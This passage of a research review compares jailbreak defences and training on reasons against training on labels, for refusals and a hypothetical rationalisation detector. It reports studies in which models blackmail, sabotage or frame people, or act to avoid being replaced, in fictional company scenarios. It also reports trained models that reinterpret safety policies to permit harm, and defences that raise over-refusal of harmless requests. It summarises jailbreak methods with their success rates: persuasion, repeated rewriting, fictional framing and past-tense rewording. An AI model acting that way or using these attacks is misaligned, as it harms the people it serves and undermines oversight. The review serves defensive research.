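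A detector could use similar background knowledge to doubt that compliance would approve a false inspection date. That knowledge would help much less when the claimed approval is for a restricted file, because real approvals of that kind are common.

Qwen3-235B's high scores suggest that a capable model can recognise most of these lies when asked, so lack of evidence was probably not the main problem for the fine-tuned detectors. Gemma's training rewarded it for finding whatever separated the lies it was shown from honest answers, and clues specific to those lies were enough. Yes/no training on rationalisations would reward a model in the same way, which is the strongest reason for caution about it.

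## Does training on intent or reasons transfer better than training on labels or refusals?

A developer could train a model to write comments on each request, such as what the person is really asking for or why the stated reason fails, instead of training a detector on yes/no labels as in the lie experiments. Several experiments suggest that this transfers better to unfamiliar cases. But most of them measure whether a model behaves well, not whether it recognises a bad reason, and few isolate the effect of the written reasons.

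### Stating the intent before answering

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned chat models to state the intent behind a request before answering it. Their method, Intent-FT, works as follows:

1. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection based on jailbreaks that real users wrote. Each request comes in a plain version and a disguised one.
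2. A teacher model, which saw both versions, wrote a passage that works out the plain request from the disguised one. It then wrote a safe answer.
3. For each harmful example, the researchers added five harmless ones. The teacher wrote an intent statement for these too, followed by a helpful answer.
4. They fine-tuned the target model to read only the request and produce the intent statement and the answer.
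5. In use, a marker placed after every request makes the model begin with an intent statement.

If the factory employee wrote "enter 1 March, it saves jobs", a model trained this way should first write that the main intent is to record a false inspection date. Yeo and colleagues left any verdict on whether the request is harmful out of the intent statement, because a wrong verdict could lead directly to a wrong refusal.

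The researchers tested three models on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 10. The table gives attack success rates for three kinds of attack. "Prompted" means that they asked the original model to analyse the intent first, without fine-tuning it. "Safety fine-tuning" means ordinary training on harmful requests paired with safe answers.

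| Model and attack | No defence | Prompted | Safety fine-tuning | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated rewriting | 88% | 32% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fictional story | 49% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attack | 90% | 17% | 92% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, repeated rewriting | 99% | 89% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fictional story | 63% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, adaptive attack | 99% | 92% | 94% | 49% |
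| GPT-4.1-mini, repeated rewriting | 98% | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fictional story | 86% | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive attack | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

Intent-FT was best or tied for best in eight of the nine rows. Its two weak results were 49% for the adaptive attack on Qwen and 40% for repeated rewriting on GPT-4.1-mini. Both attacks were much stronger than an employee adding one excuse to one message. The rewriting attack, for example, had up to 45 attempts at each request and needed only one success.

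The researchers had to change the adaptive attack's objective for Intent-FT, because the attack normally depends on how an answer begins and Intent-FT answers always begin with an intent statement. The changed attack may have been weaker, which would make Intent-FT look better in those rows.

Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 harmless requests containing words that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. Ordinary safety fine-tuning made refusals substantially more common, while Intent-FT made them rarer than in the original Llama and GPT-4.1-mini models. This is a good sign, but these requests test only whether an alarming word misleads the model. None is like the case of the employee with the signed log, whose honest request comes with a reason that resembles an excuse.

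### Was it the intent statements?

Intent-FT's training set contains disguised requests, and its answers begin with intent statements. The safety fine-tuning baseline has neither, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. That would require results for all four combinations of with and without disguised requests and with and without intent statements.

| | No disguised requests in training | Disguised requests in training |
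|---|---|---|
| No intent statements | Safety fine-tuning: weak | No clear result |
| Intent statements | Harmless examples only: weak | Intent-FT: strong |

The result at the bottom left comes from an experiment that varied the number of harmful examples from 0 to 100 and kept the 500 harmless ones. With no harmful examples, the Llama model stated intents but still gave many harmful answers. About 60 harmful examples were enough for a strong defence. Stating an intent is therefore not sufficient for a strong defence, although this model's training included no harmful requests, plain or disguised.

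The important missing result is how well training on disguised requests and safe answers works without intent statements. If it worked just as well, the statements would be unnecessary.

An experiment in the paper's appendix may fill this gap. Yeo and colleagues trained a Llama model with no prior chat training on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples, with intent statements. They compared it with a model trained "on samples without the intention, similar to Safety-FT". The model trained with intent statements gave fewer harmful answers under the rewriting attack and refused fewer harmless requests. If the baseline was trained on the same disguised requests, this is the missing comparison. But Safety-FT, their ordinary safety fine-tuning, used plain requests, so the baseline may have too.

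Another experiment gives some evidence that the intent statements themselves help. The researchers took rewriting attacks that had succeeded against the original models, added the intent statements that Intent-FT models had written for them, and ran the original models again. Far fewer attacks succeeded on Llama, and almost none on GPT-4.1-mini, though the effect on Qwen was limited. The original models had no extra training, so the added text must have caused the change, though perhaps not through its meaning. An attack tuned to one exact prompt might also fail with an irrelevant paragraph added, and the researchers don't report that control.

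A separate model can also restate the request. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned a summariser to remove persuasion from requests. They found that it also helped against two kinds of attack absent from its training, but on two of the three models they protected, an untuned summariser did nearly as well.

Intent-FT models also received their own system prompt, with instructions to work out the intent and follow safety guidelines. The prompt probably explains only part of the result, because the prompted models received similar instructions and usually did worse.

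Even if the intent statements helped, it isn't clear that the attacks were new in kind. Yeo and colleagues describe fictional settings and role play as common ways to hide a harmful intent, and one of their test attacks is a fictional story. Another team observed that most successful attacks by the rewriting method involve invented roles or scenarios. A hundred training examples based on real users' jailbreaks could easily include both tactics, and Yeo and colleagues don't report checking for this. Their results show that Intent-FT works on attacks from new sources, but to test it on new strategies they would have to remove fiction and role play from the training examples and repeat the tests.

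### The same requests with two training targets

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), who made this observation, ran a cleaner comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*. They trained models on the same plain harmful requests to produce either a direct refusal or reasoning about the request followed by a refusal. Both training sets also included helpful answers to ordinary requests.

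GPT-4o wrote the reasoning under guidelines to consider several lines of thought, review its own steps, and score their safety from 0 to 1. The refusal had to refer to the score. The researchers removed the guidelines before training so the model would learn to reason this way without instructions.

The larger version of the experiment used 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples. None of the harmful requests were disguised, so every attack except the plain requests was new to both models.

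| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Encoded text | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Repeated rewriting | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The persuasion row is the most relevant to rationalisations, because persuasion attacks use everyday techniques such as appeals to authority, emotion and what other people do. Training on reasoning roughly halved their success rate, but they still worked more than a third of the time. Persuasion and rewriting remained by far the most successful attacks. Like rationalisations, both present a harmful request as reasonable.

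More training data helped the reasoning models more consistently than the refusal models. When the researchers raised the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000, both reasoning models improved on the first five attacks in the table. Both refusal models improved on requests in the past tense but got worse on jailbreaks shared online. The success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 86% to 72% against the larger refusal model but rose from 84% to 92% against the smaller one. Against the smaller reasoning model, it fell from 72% to 44%.

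Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a standard bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which they give in informal terms:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the error on new attacks, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the training requests, $d$ is the distance between the two groups in the model's internal activity, and $\lambda$ is error that the model can't remove. Both kinds of training made $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ small. In the refusal models, the new attacks looked more like helpful requests than like harmful ones, so $d$ was large. In the reasoning models, nearly all the attacks were clearly separate from helpful requests. The formula gives only an upper limit on $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$, so a large $d$ allows failure but doesn't prove that the distance caused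 it.

They also argue that the refusal models already had the knowledge they needed. When they sampled many answers to each attack and counted the model as safe if any answer was safe, attack success fell sharply. With 64 samples, persuasion succeeded against the smaller refusal model 32% of the time instead of 92%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse 96% of requests at least once in 64 attempts.

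The reasoning alone did not produce all of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, the researchers added the parts of the target one at a time.

| Training target | Jailbreaks shared online | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 31.5% | 50% |
| Reasoning | 30% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning and self-review | 11% | 2% |
| Reasoning, self-review and a refusal based on the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning was enough for encoded text, but it made almost no difference for the shared jailbreaks until the model also reviewed its reasoning and based its answer on the result. In one example, a model noted that a request was harmful and then helped anyway. A rationalisation detector could likewise explain correctly why "everyone does it" doesn't justify a false date and then output "no rationalisation", so training has to make the verdict depend on the explanation.

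A written hint about the new strategy also helped the reasoning models. After noticing how the rewriting attacks worked, Wang and colleagues added a guideline about invented roles before each request. Attack success against the two reasoning models fell from 68% to 14% and from 58% to 4%. It did not fall for the smaller refusal model, and fell only from 94% to 84% for the larger one. The guideline meant the strategy was no longer unknown, but nobody had to collect examples or retrain the model. A developer who discovers that employees have started writing "nobody reads these forms" might be able to add a similar guideline.

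The gains were smaller in a model that had already had safety training. In the chat version of Llama-3-8B, reasoning lowered the success rate of persuasion only from 32% to 26%, while two methods that train a model through its internal activity lowered it to 4% and 2%. The usefulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they don't show whether the reasoning models would refuse a sound request that came with a persuasive reason.

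### Labels and reasons in a detector

All the results so far concern models that answer requests. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, made a similar comparison for guard models, which are closer to a rationalisation detector because they classify requests and answers as harmful or harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset in several ways, using either labels alone or a passage of reasoning before each label.

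They then tested the models on standard safety benchmarks and on two benchmarks with unfamiliar policies. One includes rules such as a ban on financial advice. The other describes settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs. The scores are F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training | Standard tests | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
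| Reasoning, then label | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Half of each, tested without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half of each, tested with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Reasoning raised scores by less than 0.01 on the standard tests and by 0.033 on new policies. Nearly all of the gain on new policies came from the benchmark with unusual settings, where the score rose from 0.818 to 0.882, compared with a rise from 0.871 to 0.876 on the other benchmark. Reasoning seems to have helped most where the model had to set aside a rule it had learned in training. A rationalisation detector has to do something similar when an employee justifies a date format by saying "everyone at the plant writes the day first", which is a sound reason in that case.

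The last two rows help separate the effect of training on reasons from the effect of writing them out at test time. The model trained on half of each did slightly better than the labels-only model even when it gave its verdict immediately, and it did better still on new policies when it reasoned first. Both effects appear real but small.

Training on reasoning also required less data. A model trained on 500 examples with reasoning scored 0.864 on new policies, higher than the model trained on the full set of labels. This may matter more than the gain in accuracy to a developer who has to pay people to judge rationalisations. Models trained on a single sentence of reasoning per example matched those trained on full passages on the standard tests, but did worse on new policies (0.854 against 0.878).

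The benefit of label training looks modest compared with a prompted baseline. The baseline, a version of Llama that had learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but had no training as a guard model, scored 0.836 on new policies. Llama trained on labels alone scored only 0.009 higher.

DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the training explanations, was given the label for each example, so it was arguing for a conclusion fixed in advance. Rationalisations often arise in people the same way. Sreedhar and colleagues filtered out explanations that mentioned the label or rambled. But if a label was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 could still have written a fluent defence of it, and the guard model would have learned from that defence. The risk is greater for rationalisations because people agree only moderately on how to label them.

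These tests also give the model each new policy in writing. A developer can write down a new rule, but usually can't write down a justification strategy that nobody has used yet. Including policy text in the training data doesn't guarantee wide transfer either. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding training examples with written policies raised a small guard model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same policy domain, but only slightly improved its scores on two other benchmarks.

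### Learning why an act is wrong

The largest effects of training on reasons appear in experiments that test a model's own behaviour when misbehaving would help it reach a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional scenarios in which one of Anthropic's Claude models works for a company and could advance its goals by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

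The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

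A third training set was much less like the test. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. This set had only 3 million tokens, but training on it reduced misbehaviour as much as training on an 85-million-token set of scenarios built to resemble the test, which had brought misbehaviour down to about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct.

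The advice set also resembles the factory example. An employee who wants to backdate a form to save jobs has a reasonable goal and a bad way of reaching it, and good advice would explain why the goal doesn't justify the false date. But Kutasov and colleagues measured the model's own conduct and did not test whether it could tell a bad reason from a sound one in somebody else's message. A model that refuses to commit blackmail might still accept "compliance approved it" as a justification.

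The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on discussions of ethical dilemmas only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so the reasons may not account for the whole effect.

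In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for a behaviour before training them on the behaviour itself. They first trained the models on many synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the behaviour.

Explaining the reasons behind examples can change what a model learns from them. In one experiment, one copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by the value of affordability. Another copy was trained on documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical examples of the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while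 the second expressed more pro-American opinions on politics and culture.

The cheese examples fitted both explanations, just as the labels on "everyone does it" and "compliance approved it" fit several rules. From those labels, a model could learn to reject appeals to other people, or to reject reasons that don't make the date true. Documents explaining why a reason fails might lead it to learn the second rule, though Li and colleagues did not try this. But the documents in their experiment shaped how the model generalised whichever explanation they contained, so a model would probably apply a mistaken theory of rationalisation to new cases as readily as a good one.

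The researchers also tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by causing harm. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, whereas this test involved long tasks with tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved | Qwen3-32B misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
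| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The test situations were new, but they were meant to provoke motives the spec had discussed, namely fear of being shut down and the claim that ends justify means. This is like training a detector on essays about why certain excuses fail and then testing it on the same excuses in an unfamiliar setting. The advantage of the documents also shrank with enough ordinary training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, it came close to zero misbehaviour without the documents.

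The same study also compared three specs that shared five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and one added more detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. The trained models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy so that it appeared to permit a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations, and Qwen3 did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time. This is a form of rationalisation, so the study shows that learning the purpose of a rule can make a model less likely to rationalise. Such a model might still be no better at noticing rationalisations in people's requests.

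### Moral reasoning on unfamiliar scenarios

In *MoralReason* (AAAI 2026), An and Du trained a small model to apply a moral theory to dilemmas it had not seen. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and human annotators had disagreed on it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the action that fitted each of three theories: utilitarianism (based on outcomes), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on character).

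Each theory had its own copy of Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. An answer earned 3 points for the right action and lost 1 for the wrong one. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory. The models were trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others, all chosen because the theories disagreed about them.

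The alignment score for a theory $f$ is

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s_{f'}/\tau}}$$

where $s_f$ measures how often the model chooses the actions that fit the theory and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The three scores add up to 1. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the choices were correct.

| Theory | Before training | Best score during training |
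|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no gain) |

Utilitarian and deontological training clearly changed the model's choices on new dilemmas, but those dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so they were new examples of a familiar kind. An and Du also chose the best point in each training run by its score on the test dilemmas, which makes the results somewhat too favourable. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

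The published label counts imply that, where the theories disagree, the utilitarian choice is the second of the two actions at least 64% of the time, and the deontological choice is the first at least 64% of the time. If the prompts kept that order, as the paper's own example does, a model could also improve its score just by favouring one position. An and Du did not train a comparison model on decisions alone, so their study can't show that rewarding the reasoning helped. The reward for reasoning counted keywords, so a model could earn it by using the vocabulary of duty or consequences without a sound argument. Training a rationalisation detector with such a reward would encourage the reliance on wording that the detector is supposed to avoid.

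### Wide transfer without written reasons

Training that rewards good conduct without requiring the model to explain it can also transfer widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data.

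The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was about 9 percentage points. Its scores rose by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and fell significantly on three.

To test transfer more strictly, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. This is a much larger change of subject than in the study of moral dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluations may still share something with the training, such as a general tendency towards honesty. That tendency would be useful for a model to learn, but the evaluations would then be only partly unfamiliar.

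They also ran a control that the Intent-FT study lacks, using the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant gains on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. The conversations alone therefore did not cause the improvement.

The trait training made the model refuse more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% in the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. But at the higher everyday rate, an office assistant would refuse about 120 more of every 10,000 ordinary requests, and some of those could be honest requests to correct a mistake.

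These results make it harder to conclude that models need written reasons to generalise. Copying good conduct in one kind of scenario helped little in the Claude experiments, but rewarding good conduct across many traits helped a lot in the OpenAI experiments, even when all the conversations were about health. The two projects differ in their models, training methods, range of behaviour and tests, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Some criteria in the OpenAI data also reward stating risks or uncertainty openly, so the model may have had some practice in giving reasons. The equivalent for a rationalisation detector would be to reward correct verdicts on many kinds of request, with sound and unsound versions of each reason, and compare the result with training on written explanations of the same examples.

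## How does adversarial training fare on attacks outside its training set?

Adversarial training, an older way to prepare a model for pleas it wasn't trained on, teaches the model to respond safely to inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, because subtle changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. For language models, the altered inputs are jailbreaks. Adversarial training usually protects models well against attacks like those in training, and much less reliably against others.

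### Training against the worst change

For each training request, an algorithm searches for the alteration most likely to produce a harmful answer. Training then adjusts the model so that this alteration fails. Together the two steps form a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x_i+\delta;\theta)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training requests, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed alterations. The loss $L$ is large when the model is likely to answer harmfully. The maximum is the search for the alterations in $\Delta$ that raise the loss most, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the resulting loss.

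Searching for attacks among real wordings is slow, so many developers alter embeddings instead. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token, and an algorithm can calculate how to change those numbers to produce an attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fast version of this method called continuous adversarial training (CAT), which includes a second loss on ordinary data to keep the model useful. The altered embeddings mostly match no real word, but training on them can also protect the model against attacks written in ordinary text.

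What matters in use is the model's performance on everything people might send. Write $\ell(x;\theta)$ for the worst loss that any allowed alteration of request $x$ can cause. The population robust risk is its average over the distribution $q$ of possible requests, and the empirical robust risk is its average over the training set:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right],\qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

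The search may not find the worst alteration, so the average loss that training actually measures, $\hat R$, can be lower than $R_{\text{emp}}$. The difference between the risk that matters and the measured one therefore has two parts:

$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{search}}$$

Suppose the training set contains "backdate the form, everyone does it". If a misspelling of that sentence would make the model comply and the algorithm doesn't find it, the search has failed. If the set contains nothing like "nobody reads these forms", its coverage is poor, and a better search around "everyone does it" may not help. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that developers have worked hard on search and neglected coverage. Testing a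 model on a strategy held out of the training set mainly tests coverage.

A rationalisation detector would need a carefully chosen $\Delta$. Changing one date in a message can turn a false record into a correct one, which changes the right verdict. Training the detector to give the same verdict on both versions would then teach it a mistake. This problem is smaller for a model that only has to avoid harmful answers, because it can refuse both versions, although this leads to over-refusal.

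### A change of tense

Models trained to refuse harmful requests have often complied when the requests were simply put in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o. It rose from 23% to 98% on R2D2, which was adversarially trained against a gradient-based attack (one that uses a model's internal calculations to find text to add). Rewording in the future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 94% on R2D2.

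Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense examples removed its weakness to requests reworded in the past tense. The researchers fine-tuned it on 394 such rewordings paired with refusals, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on other requests.

| Share of refusal examples in training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
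| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The test applied a kind of rewording already used in training to new requests, so the result shows that training fixed a known weakness but is not evidence of transfer. A developer who adds refusals of "nobody reads these forms" after employees start writing it would be making the same kind of fix, with the same risk of refusing honest requests.

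The weakness persisted in later open models. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) found that past-tense attacks succeeded 28% to 51% of the time on four of them. Fine-tuning on data with 30% refusals lowered the rates to between 0% and 8%, but one model then refused 98.5% of a set of difficult harmless questions. Their own method finds the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) linked to the attack, then temporarily rescales the output of those heads while fine-tuning the model. This lowered the rates to between 8% and 19%.

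Park and colleagues also tried two other attacks on their repaired Llama model. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for a gradient-based attack and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, another published attack. But the model also refused 67% of the difficult harmless questions, up from 29%, so part of this apparent transfer may be because the model became more likely to refuse any request.

These tests don't include the strongest commercial models of 2026. The nearest recent figures for such models concern persuasion, which is closer to rationalisation. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), single persuasion attempts succeeded 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Most attempts failed, but Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Fable 5. The comparison doesn't isolate adversarial training, so it can't show whether that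 training made the models resistant.

### Four defences and an unfamiliar attack

Hu and colleagues tested several defences on Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, using 100 harmful requests. CAT alters embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) alters activity deeper inside the model. MixAT-GCG combines embedding changes with persuasive rewordings and a gradient-based attack. Circuit breakers, a related defence, redirect the internal activity that leads to harmful answers.

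The table gives attack success rates. "Generated prompts" are natural-language prompts from a diffusion language model, which models prompts and answers together.

| Defence | Gradient-based | Repeated rewriting | Random text changes | Plain request | Generated prompts | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
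| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Against the four earlier defences, the gradient-based attack succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time, but the generated prompts succeeded 77% to 94% of the time. A developer who tested only the gradient-based attack would have thought any of these models was well protected.

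Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT-GCG failed because it trains on attacks, such as gradient-based ones, that are tailored to one model. That can't be the whole explanation, because its training mix contains many more persuasive rewordings than gradient-based attacks. Training on many kinds of persuasion apparently still left the model vulnerable to other natural-language prompts.

Distributional adversarial training aims to cover a wider range of attacks. A diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. The target model was then trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each request, with CAT's embedding changes applied to them. This cut the success rate of generated prompts to 32%.

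But the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, so the 32% figure doesn't measure performance on a held-out attack. The equivalent for a detector would be to train it on "nobody reads these forms" in requests about inspections and test it on the same excuse in requests about hospital bills.

The last two rows of the table are more informative about transfer. After training on generated prompts without embedding changes, random text changes still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the embedding changes reduced this to 0%, the same rate as CAT alone. The generated prompts did provide some protection against other kinds of attack, roughly halving the success rate of the gradient-based and rewriting attacks.

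In a separate experiment, raising the number of effective generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of that attack from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead left it at 61%, higher than the 54% from training on one effective prompt. This suggests that a few excuses that sway the model could help a developer more than many weak ones, at least within one kind of excuse.

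Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the robust risk on generated prompts, then

$$\left|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{gen}}\right|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where the loss never exceeds $M$ in size. The quantity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generated prompts differ from the prompts that naturally lead to the same harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a model that does well on generated prompts also does well in general. If it is 1, the bound allows any difference.

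This guarantee doesn't help much with strategies that hardly anyone uses yet. The population risk is an average, so an excuse that appears in 1% of harmful requests adds little to that average even if the excuse always works. Once employees notice that it works, more of them will use it, and $q$ will change.

### Where the protection did transfer

CAT's results are good evidence that adversarial training can protect against attacks outside its training set. CAT trained only on altered embeddings, yet on Llama3-8B it cut the success rate of random text changes from 99% to 0% and that of the gradient-based attack from 39% to 4%. The success rate of rewriting, in which another model revises the request after each failure, fell from 30% to 13%.

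In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained models in several ways and tested each against the same attacks, using 40 harmful requests. The results form something close to a transfer matrix.

| Model | Training | Persuasion | Repeated rewriting | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None added | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Zephyr-7B | Persuasion | 2.5% | 15% | 55% |
| Zephyr-7B | Gradient-based (R2D2) | 65% | 7.5% | 0% |
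| Zephyr-7B | Embeddings (CAT) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Llama3-8B | None added | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Persuasion | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Embeddings (CAT) | 30% | 70% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None added | 60% | 97.5% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Persuasion | 35% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Embeddings (CAT) | 27.5% | 65% | 12.5% |

Training on persuasion protected the two smaller models well against rewriting, perhaps because both attacks present a harmful request as reasonable. It gave little or no protection against the gradient-based attack on Llama or Qwen. Llama's rise from 47.5% to 52.5% is a difference of only two requests, at 2.5 points each, and could easily be chance. On the much larger Qwen model, persuasion training didn't work well even against persuasion.

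Differences between implementations can reverse a conclusion about transfer. In this table, CAT did not protect Llama against rewriting, but Hu and colleagues found that it more than halved the attack's success on the same model. They changed CAT's losses and used a different version of the attack.

Persuasion is the category most like rationalisation, but the 2.5% scores are for techniques that were also used in training. The training rewordings drew on all 40 techniques in a list by Zeng and colleagues, including appeals to authority. A researcher could repeat the experiment with the authority techniques left out of training and see whether the model still resists them. That would be very close to testing a held-out justification strategy, and the training costs for the smaller models were under $20.

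### Training on plain requests alone

A recent defence transferred well without training on any attacks. *AttentionSwitch*, by Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to turn the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads up or down, depending on the text. The researchers trained it on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, varied the type of harmful example, and tested five models on nine kinds of harmful prompt.

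| Harmful examples in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| A mixture of all three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests was almost as effective as training on the mixture. Six of the nine kinds of prompt are gradient-based, so the averages mostly reflect those prompts. But the defence also transferred to human-written jailbreaks, whose average rejection rate rose from 57% to 94% after training on plain requests alone.

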